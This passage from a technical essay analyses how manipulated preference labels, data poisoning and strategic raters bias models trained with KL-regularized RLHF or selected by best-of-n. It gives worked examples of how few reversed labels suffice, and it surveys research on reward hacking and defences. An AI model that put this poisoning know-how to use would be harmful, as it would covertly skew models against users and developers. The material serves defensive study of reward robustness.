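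average of g under π* − average of g under π_ref = Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the reference policy. It is positive if responses with a high g tend to have a high exp(r/β). The average of g under π* equals the reference average of g × exp(r/β) divided by Z, where Z is the reference average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference average of g leaves this covariance divided by Z.

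For a feature that a response either has or lacks, their Corollary 2 simplifies this to

change in probability = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the feature's probability under the reference policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among responses with and without it. In the shoe example at β = 1, p is 0.2, m₁ is 1, m₀ is 1.63 and Z is 1.505. The change is −0.067, which takes the brand from 0.2 to the 0.133 found earlier.

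We measure a manipulator's gain relative to honest training, so the honest policy replaces π_ref and the shift s replaces r. The gain in expected utility u is then Cov(u, exp(s/β)) / E[exp(s/β)], where the covariance and the expectation are both taken under the honest policy. For small s/β, this is roughly Cov(u, s)/β.

The covariance also shows which rewards are worth raising. Suppose the honest policy recommends the brand outright 20% of the time, mentions it favourably 40% of the time and omits it otherwise. The manipulator values these responses at 1, 0.9 and 0. At β = 0.1, raising the reward of the outright recommendation by 0.12 increases its probability by 25 points but expected utility by only 0.14, because much of that added probability comes from favourable mentions. Raising both rewards by 0.12 increases expected utility by 0.22.

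### How a few responses can reverse the effect

When regularization is strong, exp(r/β) is nearly linear in r, so whether training makes a feature more or less common depends on average rewards. Theorem 2 of Shapira and colleagues shows that if a feature's covariance with the reward under the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is positive, then training makes the feature more common for every β above some threshold. The theorem does not cover β below the threshold, where training can make the feature less common.

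They construct an example in which one group of responses has a steady, modest reward, while the other usually scores zero but occasionally scores very high. To add a manipulator to this example, suppose the honest policy names the brand half the time, and false labels raise the reward of every brand-naming response by 0.12. The reward model has also learned an unintended pattern from those labels, which raises the reward of 1% of the other responses by 0.36. The average gain is then 0.12 for responses that name the brand and 0.0036 for those that don't.

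The brand's probability rises from 50% to 70% at β = 0.12, but only to 60% at β = 0.06. Below about β = 0.053 it drops under the original 50%, and at β = 0.036 it is only 11%. This happens because each response's multiplier is exponential in its reward gain divided by β, so lowering β favors the responses that gained most. At β = 0.036, the multiplier is 28 for a brand-naming response and about 22,000 for the rare alternatives that also gained reward. Those are only 1% of the alternatives, but they raise the average multiplier across all alternatives to about 220.

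An appendix to the same paper proves a lemma that explains the reversal. As 1/β increases, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g and r under the policy for the current β. This policy changes as β falls, and once the exceptions make up a noticeable share of the output, the responses without the brand have the higher average shift, so the covariance turns negative.

The same effect can help a manipulator whose favored responses mostly do badly, provided a few of them score extremely well. A few very low scores can also make the average misleading. Suppose 90% of brand-naming responses beat the alternatives 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Brand-naming responses win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average score is about 0.09 below that of the alternatives, because the 10% score so low. Theorem 2, applied to the alternatives, correctly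 predicts that training makes the brand rarer when β is large enough, but the predicted fall is tiny. The direction reverses before β falls to 1, where a brand that started at 50% reaches 57.5%.

So a developer can't learn the direction of a manipulation at small β from average scores or win rates alone. The upper end of the score distribution matters most, and samples from the reference policy contain few responses in that range. A matching theorem holds for best-of-n selection, with a power of the response's rank in place of exp(r/β).

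### Honest feedback grows by the same factor

It might seem that a developer could choose β large enough to suppress the manipulation but small enough to keep the benefit of honest feedback. Close to the reference policy, this is impossible. Split the reward into an honest part h and a manipulated part s. To first order, the change in any feature g is

[ Cov(g, h) + Cov(g, s) ] / β

with both covariances taken under the reference policy. Halving β doubles both contributions and leaves their ratio alone. Take a favored response that starts at 50%, with an honest gap of 0.5 and a shift of 0.12. At β = 10, honest feedback lowers its probability by 1.25 points and manipulation adds back 0.3. At β = 5 the figures are 2.5 and 0.6. In both cases, manipulation cancels 24% of the honest effect.

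For smaller β the two effects no longer grow in proportion, as the three cases showed. But the best policy still depends only on the sum h + s, divided by β. Reducing β therefore makes whichever response the sum ranks first more common, even when manipulation has put the worse response first. To change the ranking, the developer has to correct the reward.

Developers also rely on this sensitivity. Xu describes how a small bonus for correct formatting, or a small penalty for length, can decide between otherwise equally good answers and abruptly change a model's style. Raising β enough to weaken the effect of a false label worth 0.12 equally weakens the effect of a legitimate formatting bonus of 0.12.

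In one sense, however, a larger β makes the policy more robust. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) interprets the KL penalty as preparation for an adversary who changes the rewards in the worst possible way. If training has made a response more common, the adversary lowers its reward by β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] in the worst case. For a response whose probability has doubled, the reduction is 0.69 at β = 1 but only 0.069 at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore prepares the policy for larger errors in the reward, whether they come from manipulation or ordinary noise.

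### The developer's trade-off

When the developer trains on the manipulated reward, the value of the honest objective falls by β times the KL divergence of the manipulated policy from the honest one, as the derivation of π* implies. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) uses the same quantity to score algorithms that have to learn an unknown reward. For the gap of 0.1 and the shift of 0.12, this loss is 0.002 at β = 1 and 0.084 at β = 0.01.

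When the manipulation raises the reward of one response, or one group of responses, by δ, the loss is at most δ times the policy gain. This is because the manipulated policy does at least as well as the honest one on the manipulated objective, and its only advantage there is δ times the extra probability of the favored responses. In the example, the loss therefore stays below 0.12 however small β is. By this measure, manipulation that succeeds only in near-ties does little harm, because honest raters only slightly preferred the response that lost.

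But a near-tie in the scores can mean either that raters are indifferent or that they disagree strongly and in equal numbers, as they might on a political question. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same score difference in both cases. Raters may also miss something that matters to users, such as who stands to gain from the recommendation.

Suppose the developer cares about how often the model gives the better answer, regardless of the score difference. On 80% of prompts, the better answer leads by 1 and nobody manipulates the labels. On the remaining 20%, which are contested, the better answer leads by 0.1 under honest labels, and a shift of 0.12 puts the worse answer ahead by 0.02. The reference policy gives both answers equally often.

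| β | Better answer, clear prompts | Better answer, contested prompts | Overall, with manipulation | Overall, honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 49.5% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 48.3% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 46.7% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| 0.05 | 100.0% | 40.1% | 88.0% | 97.6% |
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 11.9% | 82.4% | 100.0% |

With honest labels, a smaller β is always better in this example, which leaves out fluency, diversity and errors in the reward model. With manipulation, the best β is about 0.15. At that value the model already handles the clear prompts almost perfectly, so reducing β further helps little on those and makes the contested prompts worse. Raising β from 0.15 to 1 nearly removes the effect of the manipulation but lowers performance on the clear prompts by 27 points.

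The best β depends on the size of the clear leads, and would be about 0.08 if they were 0.5 instead of 1. Cutting the share of contested prompts from 20% to 5% has less effect, moving the best β only to about 0.12. If the developer weighted each prompt by its honest score difference, moving from the best β to zero would reduce the total by only about 1%. So the case for stronger regularization in this example depends on the belief that some near-ties matter more than their scores suggest.

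The example also assumes that the shift is small and bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors that can be arbitrarily large. It proves that if the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, loosening the KL penalty can achieve arbitrarily high true utility. That result needs true utility that can keep growing until it outweighs the error. It is consistent with the table because there the better answer's honest lead on contested prompts is fixed at 0.1 and the shift exceeds it.

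If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are more common, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the original model. The KL penalty is then a poor defence, because moving a small amount of probability barely increases it. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. If that response has an erroneous score of 1,000, expected reward rises by 10, while 99% of the model's answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in reward models and found results consistent with light tails, but they warn that future reward sources may be different.

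## Derivation: how best-of-n selection amplifies a reward shift

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring of n draws from the reference policy, so a reward shift, however large, matters only if it changes which response scores highest. Even a very small shift can do this when the top scores are nearly tied.

### From scores to ranks

Imagine all possible responses to a prompt lined up along the interval from 0 to 1, from the lowest score to the highest. Each takes up a length equal to its probability under the reference policy. Drawing a response then amounts to picking a random point on the interval, and best-of-n picks n points and keeps the one furthest to the right. That point lies below t only if all n points do, which has probability t^n. Best-of-n therefore returns a response that occupies the stretch from v to U with probability

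U^n − v^n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this formula for scores without ties. The upper end, U, is the response's reward quantile: the probability that a fresh draw scores no higher than this response. When the stretch is very short, the difference is close to its length times the slope of t^n, which gives

probability under best-of-n ≈ π_ref(y) × n U(y)^(n−1)

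Like KL-regularized training, then, best-of-n multiplies each reference probability by a weight, but the weight is n times a power of the quantile instead of exp(r/β)/Z. Shapira and colleagues give the consequence for any feature g of a response in their Theorem 3:

average of g under best-of-n − average of g under π_ref = n Cov( g, U^(n−1) )

The covariance is taken under the reference policy. Both formulas are exact when scores vary continuously. If a single response has a large probability, we need U^n − v^n to calculate its chance of being selected. For a top-ranked response with probability 0.2 and two draws, this difference gives 0.36, whereas the weight gives 0.4.

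At n = 16, the weight is 16 at the top of the ranking, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 at the median. It passes 1 at about the 83rd percentile, so only the top 17% of responses become more common.

The result doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change what best-of-n returns, as Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. In training, the same multiplication would be equivalent to dividing β by ten.

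### When a shift changes the ranking

In the shoe example, the reference policy recommends the brand with probability 0.2, and the three reversed labels cut the neutral response's lead from 0.49 to 0.36, so the neutral response still ranks first. With four draws, best-of-n recommends the brand only if all four draws do, which has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.16% both before and after the manipulation. The false labels therefore don't change the best-of-n result, although in training at β = 1 they raise the probability of recommending the brand by 1.5 percentage points.

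Now suppose the honest lead is 0.1 and the shift is 0.12, so the brand moves ahead by 0.02. Best-of-n then recommends the brand whenever at least one of the four draws does, and the probability rises from 0.16% to 59%. It would still be 59% if the brand were ahead by 20 instead of 0.02.

In general, a response that has probability p under the reference policy and holds the top rank occupies the stretch from 1 − p to 1, so best-of-n returns it with probability

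1 − (1 − p)^n

A top-ranked response with p = 1% reaches 14.9% at n = 16, 47.4% at n = 64 and 92.4% at n = 256.

Exact ties are the manipulator's best case. If all responses have the same honest score and the developer breaks ties at random, best-of-n reproduces the reference policy. Any positive shift to the reward of a response with 5% probability, however small, then raises that probability to 56% at n = 16. Xu found that a trained policy can jump like this only when there is no regularization at all. Best-of-n can do so for every n above 1, though the jump is smaller when n is smaller.

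Real reward models give different scores to most responses, so a shift usually carries a response past some of its rivals but not all of them. Suppose the scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The favored responses have total probability p and the same distribution of scores as the rest, and manipulation raises each of their scores by δ. If p is small, a favored response wins with probability

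p ∫ n φ(z) Φ(z + δ/s)^(n−1) dz

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Differentiating with respect to δ at zero and integrating by parts gives p × m_n / s, where m_n is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. The same calculation for any p adds a factor of 1 − p, so

gain ≈ p(1 − p) × δ × m_n / s

At n = 16, m_n is 1.77. With s = 1, a shift of 0.12 raises a group that makes up 5% of sampled responses to only 6.1% of selected ones, compared with 56% when the same shift breaks a tie. The effect therefore depends on the size of the shift relative to the differences in score among the strongest candidates. When the model's answers to a prompt all score about the same, a small shift is enough to reorder them.

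Like reducing β, increasing n can reverse the effect of a manipulation. In the earlier example, false labels raise the scores of the half of responses that name the brand by 0.12 and the scores of 1% of the others by 0.36. If all honest scores tie, the responses raised by 0.36 rank first, followed by those that name the brand. The top-ranked responses have a total probability of 0.5%, so a sample of 16 usually contains none of them, and best-of-n selects a response that names the brand 92% of the time. At n = 256, the sample usually contains at least one, and the brand's share falls to 28%.

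### A cap of n

Best-of-n can only return a response that it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a response at least once in n attempts is at most n times its probability. So best-of-n can't multiply a response's reference probability by more than n, whatever the reward model does. KL-regularized training has no such limit. At β = 0.02, a reward shift of 0.41 can raise a response's probability from one in a billion to about one half, while best-of-256 can raise it to at most about one in four million.

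The cap limits the increase over the reference policy, but the increase over honest selection can be far greater. If a response has a 1% probability under the reference policy and honest raters rank it last, honest best-of-16 selects it with probability 0.01¹⁶. False labels that move it to the top raise this to 14.9%.

The cap also limits the damage from extremely high scores. Kwa and colleagues showed that a rare response with a large enough erroneous score can outweigh the KL penalty. Best-of-n treats a score of 1,000 like any other top score, so at n = 16 a one-in-a-million response appears at most 0.0016% of the time. If very high scores are common enough, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite and the KL-regularized optimum does not exist, but best-of-n still works. The known results on how similar the two methods are therefore assume bounded rewards and some regularity conditions, as *Tail-Aware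 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

For years, papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. The bound is 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 4.55 nats at n = 256.

The bound is close to the true value when the model rarely draws the same response twice. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the error is less than 0.005 nats at n = 16. Long free-form answers may meet this condition, but short ones such as "yes" or a brand name don't.

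With two equally likely responses, the divergence can't exceed log 2 = 0.69 nats, which is the divergence from always giving the better response, but the formula's value keeps growing with n. Likewise, if manipulation gives the highest reward to a response with a reference probability of 10%, best-of-256 returns it almost every time, and the true divergence is log 10 = 2.30 nats, about half of the formula's value.

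The bound depends only on n, so it holds whether or not the scores have been manipulated. A developer can limit how far the output moves by limiting n, but this doesn't show which direction it moves in. The win rate doesn't show the direction either. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% at n = 16. This rate is measured with the same reward model that makes the selection, so it can reach 94% even if that model has been manipulated.

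### An equivalent β

In general, no β corresponds exactly to a given n, but there is a simple approximation when scores are normally distributed.

Let the scores have mean zero and standard deviation s under the reference policy. Their density is proportional to exp(−r²/(2s²)), and KL-regularized training multiplies it by exp(r/β). Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal density with the same standard deviation and a mean of s²/β. Best-of-n, for its part, raises the average score to s × m_n, and for large n, m_n is roughly √(2 ln n). Setting the two averages equal gives

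β ≈ s / √(2 ln n)

The divergences roughly agree too. The KL-regularized policy has a divergence of s²/(2β²), which equals ln n at this β, about one nat more than the best-of-n figure. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that when scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain in average reward grows at most in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. For normal scores, the KL-regularized policy's gain is exactly s√(2 KL).

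| n | β from s/√(2 ln n) | β from the true average maximum, s/m_n | KL bound for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 s | 0.97 s | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 0.42 s | 0.57 s | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 0.35 s | 0.43 s | 3.17 nats |
| 256 | 0.30 s | 0.35 s | 4.55 nats |
| 1,024 | 0.27 s | 0.31 s | 5.93 nats |

The simple formula underestimates β, especially when n is small. Setting β = s/m_n also gives the correct response to a small shift, because p(1 − p)δ/β then equals the gain of p(1 − p) × δ × m_n/s.

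By this measure, best-of-n is strong regularization. Solving the approximation for n gives n = exp(s²/(2β²)), which is about 270,000 for β = 0.2 s and 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.1 s. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work, no feasible number of draws comes near the pressure that β = 0.1 applies in training, at least if training reaches its optimum.

However, the conversion depends heavily on the shape of the score distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that for continuous scores the two methods produce identical policies only if the scores have a maximum and their distances below it are exponentially distributed. In that case the matching coefficient is s/(n − 1), which is 0.07 s at n = 16 instead of 0.42 s. Best-of-n is therefore much more sensitive to small shifts than the table suggests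 when many answers score just below the maximum, as they might when most answers are good.

Even for normal scores, a KL-regularized policy with the same average score as best-of-16 is a different policy. It keeps the original spread of scores, whereas best-of-16 narrows the spread to just over half of the original. However, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the KL divergence per token between the two methods goes to zero as responses get longer. Their proof assumes that the reward is a sum of local rewards along the text and that n grows exponentially with length. For a 200-token response and a budget of 0.05 nats per token, n would be about 22,000.

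### Selection after training

If a developer trains a model against a manipulated reward model and then uses the same reward model to choose among the trained model's outputs, the manipulation acts twice. In the earlier example, a response has a 5% probability and ties with the rest until false labels raise its score by 0.12. Training alone at β = 0.1 raises its probability to 14.9%, and best-of-16 alone raises it to 56%. With both, selection starts from 14.9%, and the probability reaches 1 − 0.851¹⁶ = 92%.

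For normal scores and small shifts, the two stages combine neatly. Training raises the log-odds of the favored responses by δ/β, and selection adds about δ × m_n/s, so the whole system behaves as if

1/β_total = 1/β + m_n/s

With s = 1, training at β = 0.5 and then applying best-of-16 gives a combined coefficient of 0.27. The training coefficient alone would understate the system's sensitivity by almost half.

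Best-of-n outputs can also be used as training data. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 2 models learned partly from such outputs. If the trained model reproduces the selected distribution exactly, running best-of-n again on its outputs multiplies the two values of n, because the best of 16 responses that are each the best of 16 is the best of 256. The probability of a top-ranked response then rises from 1% to 14.9% in the first round and 92.4% in the second.

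Selecting with a different reward model prevents this amplification if that model's labels come from other raters. In the example, selecting with a second reward model that was trained on honest labels and scores all responses equally leaves the favored response at 14.9%, and selecting with one that ranks it last nearly eliminates it. A second reward model trained on the same false labels does not prevent the amplification.

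### Softer, randomized and tuned selection

Researchers have proposed several changes to best-of-n to make it less vulnerable to flawed scores. Most keep the reward model's ranking but follow it less strictly.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) samples one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of taking the highest-scoring one (the paper writes λ for β). As n grows, the output distribution approaches the KL-regularized optimum for that β. For scores between 0 and 1, their divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This bound guarantees a divergence within 0.1 nats after 14 draws at β = 0.5, but only after about 55,000 at β = 0.1.

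The theorem guarantees closeness to the optimum for the given scores, even if those scores are wrong, so it doesn't protect against a false score. The lottery itself limits the effect of a false score because, for any fixed set of candidates, it is a KL-regularized policy over that set. The ceiling derived earlier therefore applies, and a shift with range δ changes the probability of any outcome by at most tanh(δ/(4β)). Averaging over all possible sets of candidates preserves this limit. At β = 0.1, a shift of 0.12 can therefore move no probability by more than 29 percentage points, whatever n is and wherever the error is placed. Plain best-of-n has no comparable limit, because a shift of 0.001 that breaks a tie can move a probability by 51 percentage points at n = 16.

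*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that favor plain best-of-n if the scores are accurate and the lottery with an intermediate β if they aren't. The error measure in these bounds depends on β. For large β it is close to the average squared error, so a false score on a rare response barely affects it. As β approaches zero it becomes the largest squared error on any response, and a single planted score can determine it. In the paper's experiment, which used a language model to judge true quality, quality declined at large n when the reward model was weak, and softer selection reduced the decline.

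Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, randomize n instead. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, sets n to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the output distribution is nearly identical to a KL-regularized optimum, with a gap of at most 0.007 nats in their numerical checks. Users can therefore change the level of regularization without retraining. The randomness hardly helps against a planted error. If the top-ranked response has probability p, the method returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)exp(−μp). For p = 5% and an average of 16 draws (μ = 15), this is 55%, compared with 56% for a fixed n of 16.

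The same paper offers a way to choose n. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a class of methods including best-of-n, average true reward either moves steadily in one direction as selection gets stronger or has a single turning point. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the peak. It has to be calibrated once, using true rewards for a sample of responses, which a more expensive model could supply. In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the reward model wrong only about the top 5%. From around 50 draws onwards, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n.

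A manipulator can evade this calibration by targeting few prompts. Suppose that on 99% of prompts the reward model correctly ranks the better of two equally likely answers first, while on the other 1% false labels make it rank first a bad answer that has a 5% probability before selection. Setting n to 11 returns a good answer most often overall, but the model still gives the planted answer on 43% of responses to the targeted prompts. Tuning n separately for those prompts would expose the problem, but the developer would first have to know which prompts they are.

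### Limits that hold for any number of draws

In plain best-of-n, increasing n widens the search for good answers but also increases exposure to scoring errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the method's shortfall in true reward by a sum of two terms. One falls roughly as 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other is √(n × ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on responses from the reference policy. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows as fast as the second term, using errors on rare responses that appear only when n is large.

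A saboteur could create such an error by raising the score of one worthless response from the minimum reward, 0, to the maximum, 1. If the response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average squared error is only 0.0001, and the reward model looks excellent in ordinary tests. Best-of-16 returns the response 0.16% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster when a policy concentrates on rare responses. The ideal policy then multiplies each reference probability by a weight that rises linearly rather than exponentially with the score and is zero below a threshold. With rewards between 0 and 1, the weight is at most 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1. The planted response therefore appears at most about 0.11% of the time under that policy, however many draws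 the developer uses to approximate it. The KL-regularized weight can reach exp(10), or about 22,000, at the same β.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule, which is to draw many responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. This can't raise any response's probability by much more than a factor of M. Plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal by win rate, the measure they use, but Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal for average reward. Both groups agree that too large an n is harmful.

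These theorems cover any error of a given size, whether accidental or deliberate, but they are informative only if the error is small on the prompt in question. Sriraman and Block measure the error as the rate at which the reward model misorders two random responses. Moving a response with 5% probability from last place to first misorders 9.5% of pairs. With M = 16, their bound on the loss is then at least 1.5 before constant factors, which is more than the largest possible loss. If the manipulator targets only 1% of prompts, the average error over all prompts is below 0.1%, so the developer may wrongly conclude that the bound is informative on every prompt.

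The next table compares the methods on a favored response that starts at 5% and ties with all other responses until manipulation raises its score.

| Method | Shift of 0.001 | Shift of 0.12 | Shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized training, β = 0.1 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 99.99% |
| Plain best-of-16 | 56.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| Best-of-Poisson, 16 draws on average | 55.1% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Soft best-of-16, β = 0.1 | 5.0% | 13.4% | 56.0% |
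| Random choice from the top 1/16 of many draws | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.7% | 62.0% |

Methods that use only ranks respond fully to the smallest shift, and increasing the shift has no further effect. Choosing from the top 1/16 looks worst here because the planted response fills most of that fraction, but it selects that response at most 80% of the time, while plain best-of-n passes 80% at n = 32. Soft best-of-n responds weakly to small shifts and limits the effect of large ones, so it is the safest of these methods when the size of the error is unknown. The same mechanism also weakens the influence of genuine differences in score.

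### Changing the ranking

To recover from a manipulated ranking, the developer needs information that the scores don't contain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates how typical each response is by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. A large prediction error suggests an unusual response, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from each candidate's score at selection time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary selection peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On the harder BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which the network had not seen in training, the penalty raised final accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, well short of the 18.5% peak.

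The method assumes that the reward model is accurate on typical responses and inaccurate on unusual ones. That is plausible for accidental errors and for a planted response that looks like gibberish. But a fluent answer that recommends a brand of shoe is typical if the model already gives it one time in twenty. The network will have been trained on many similar answers, so the penalty on it will be small. If manipulated training has already made such answers more common, they will look even more typical.

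A second, trusted score is another source of information. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several scores, including the reference model's own log-probability, and fits their weights to maximize a trusted reward on a set of calibration prompts. This can reduce the influence of a manipulated reward model and so restore the right order. It fails if the trusted reward comes from the same raters, or if the calibration prompts miss the targeted topic.

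*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested softer selection and fitted weights against deliberately introduced errors. A robot policy proposed up to 75 actions at each step, and a simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers either added noise to the simulator's predicted object positions or made the simulated robot arm respond too weakly or too strongly. These errors did not favor any action the researchers had chosen, so a real saboteur could do more damage.

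Over 60 task settings, increasing n from 1 to 75 still raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. In some tasks, more draws made the results worse. With noisy positions, the score for placing a frying pan rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between n = 5 and n = 75, while the true score of the chosen actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Even with a filter that discarded every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe actions selected on a fixed set of recorded decisions rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75.

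Softer selection raised safe completion at n = 75 from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, but only from 44.5% to 45.8% when positions were noisy. Fitted weights helped less consistently. In one group of tasks with an over-responsive arm, they raised safe completion from 68%, the rate for soft selection on the original weights, to 86%. Across all 57 held-out settings with an over-responsive arm, they raised it only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and with an under-responsive arm they made both safety and completion worse.

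## Theorems: what strategic raters and data attackers can gain, and the proposed remedies

A shift of δ in the reward raises the favored response's log-odds by δ/β. A manipulator therefore needs a shift of βL to raise the log-odds by L, so halving β halves the required shift.

To see how many labels manipulation takes, suppose honest raters judge two responses equally good and split 1,000 comparisons 500 to 500. The reference policy gives the response the manipulator favors 5% of the time. The manipulator wants 50%, which requires raising the log-odds by log 19 = 2.94. The manipulator can reverse existing labels or add new comparisons that the favored response wins.

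| β | Reward shift needed | Labels to reverse | Labels to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 450 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 73 | 171 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 37 | 79 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 15 | 30 |

When honest raters prefer the rival by Δ, a manipulator must shift the reward gap by Δ + β(t − a) to reach log-odds t, where a is the log-odds under the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the required shift falls toward Δ rather than zero, because the manipulator still has to overturn the honest ranking.

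A larger β can also reduce the shift a manipulator needs when the goal is only to slow the favored response's decline, so that t is below a. In the shoe example, keeping the brand at 10% takes a shift of 0.41 at β = 0.1 but only 0.08 at β = 0.5.

### How many comparisons an attacker must add

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many comparisons an attacker must add to an honest dataset to make training produce a chosen target policy. Rewards are linear in known features of the responses. The attacker knows the whole set-up and can invent a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. For KL-regularized training, their upper bound has the form

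added comparisons ≤ C₁ β² (D − ε′)² + C₂ n

Here D is the KL divergence of the target policy from the reference policy, ε′ is the divergence from the target that the attacker will tolerate, and n is the number of honest comparisons. C₁ and C₂ depend mainly on how well the honest data cover the features. Doubling β quadruples the first term and does not change the second. When β is small, the second term dominates, and the bound is proportional to n.

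The β² scaling is easiest to understand when there are no honest data. The reward that makes the target policy optimal is β log[π_target(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant, so its parameters grow in proportion to β. The paper's fitting procedure penalizes the squared size of the parameters, and the number of comparisons needed to overcome that penalty grows with the same square. This holds only if the attacker can freely invent pairs, because a smaller reward requires pairs that differ more. If the difference between two responses is limited, the number of comparisons eventually falls only in proportion to β as β shrinks, like the number of reversed labels in the table.

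The bound for β = 0 covers only deterministic targets. It grows with the number of situations, the number of actions, and the margin by which the target must beat its alternatives. If the attacker accepts a tiny margin, the bound falls to a single comparison, though the two responses compared may have to be very different.

None of this proves that a larger β makes attacks harder. An upper bound guarantees that an attack of a certain size succeeds, but a better attack might need far fewer comparisons. Proving hardness takes a lower bound, and Nika and colleagues have one only for DPO. That bound doesn't contain β, and it becomes uninformative once the honest dataset is large enough. Better evidence is that, at the optimum, any attack that raises the log-odds by L must shift the relative reward by exactly βL.

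### When raters misreport to get their way

Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study k strategic raters with linear reward functions, prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are manipulable.

One of their examples has two raters and two responses. Response A is worth 0.5 to each rater, while response B is worth 0.75 to rater 1 and 0 to rater 2. If both raters report honestly, A wins. If rater 1 instead reports that A is worth 0, B wins and rater 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

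Their analysis leaves out the KL penalty. To add it, suppose the developer sums the two reported rewards and the reference policy is equally likely to give either response. The false report moves B's total reward from 0.25 below the other response's to 0.25 above it, and rater 1's expected utility rises by 0.25 × tanh(0.125/β). A larger β makes this gain smaller but never zero. It is 0.03 at β = 1, 0.21 at β = 0.1 and almost the full 0.25 at β = 0.01.

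A positive β also gives raters new incentives to exaggerate, because every change in the reported rewards then changes the policy a little. Without the KL penalty, an exaggeration that leaves the top response unchanged achieves nothing. If a rater overstates all their preferences by a small fraction, their expected utility rises at a rate of Var(u)/β, where Var(u) is the variance of their true utility under the current policy. This rate is positive unless the rater is indifferent between the responses.

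Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion even when the developer normalizes the reports so that no group can simply scale up its own. In their model, groups submit whole reward models and the developer maximizes total reward minus a penalty such as KL. If a group values some responses more than others and values even the worst one above zero, it can gain by understating that response's value, whatever the other groups report. If it values the worst response at zero, it can still gain by misreporting under a further technical condition, which they argue is very likely to hold.

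### How much damage one rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one rater gains a little by misreporting and the others lose far more. Response A has a total value of about 0.99, all of it to the other raters. Response B is worth 0.1 to rater 1 and nothing to anyone else, but it has a lot of a feature that no rater values. Rater 1 claims to value that feature as highly as the others together value A. The reported total for B then exceeds A's by 0.005, so the policy switches to B and total welfare falls from about 0.99 to 0.1. With other values, nearly all the welfare can be lost.

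A positive β helps a lot here because B's lead is so small. With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the manipulated policy chooses B only 51% of the time and welfare falls to 0.53. At β = 0.001, it chooses B 99% of the time. But this protection depends on limiting how strong a preference one rater can report. If rater 1 could claim to value the feature twice as highly, B would lead by 1.0 and welfare would collapse again, even at β = 0.1.

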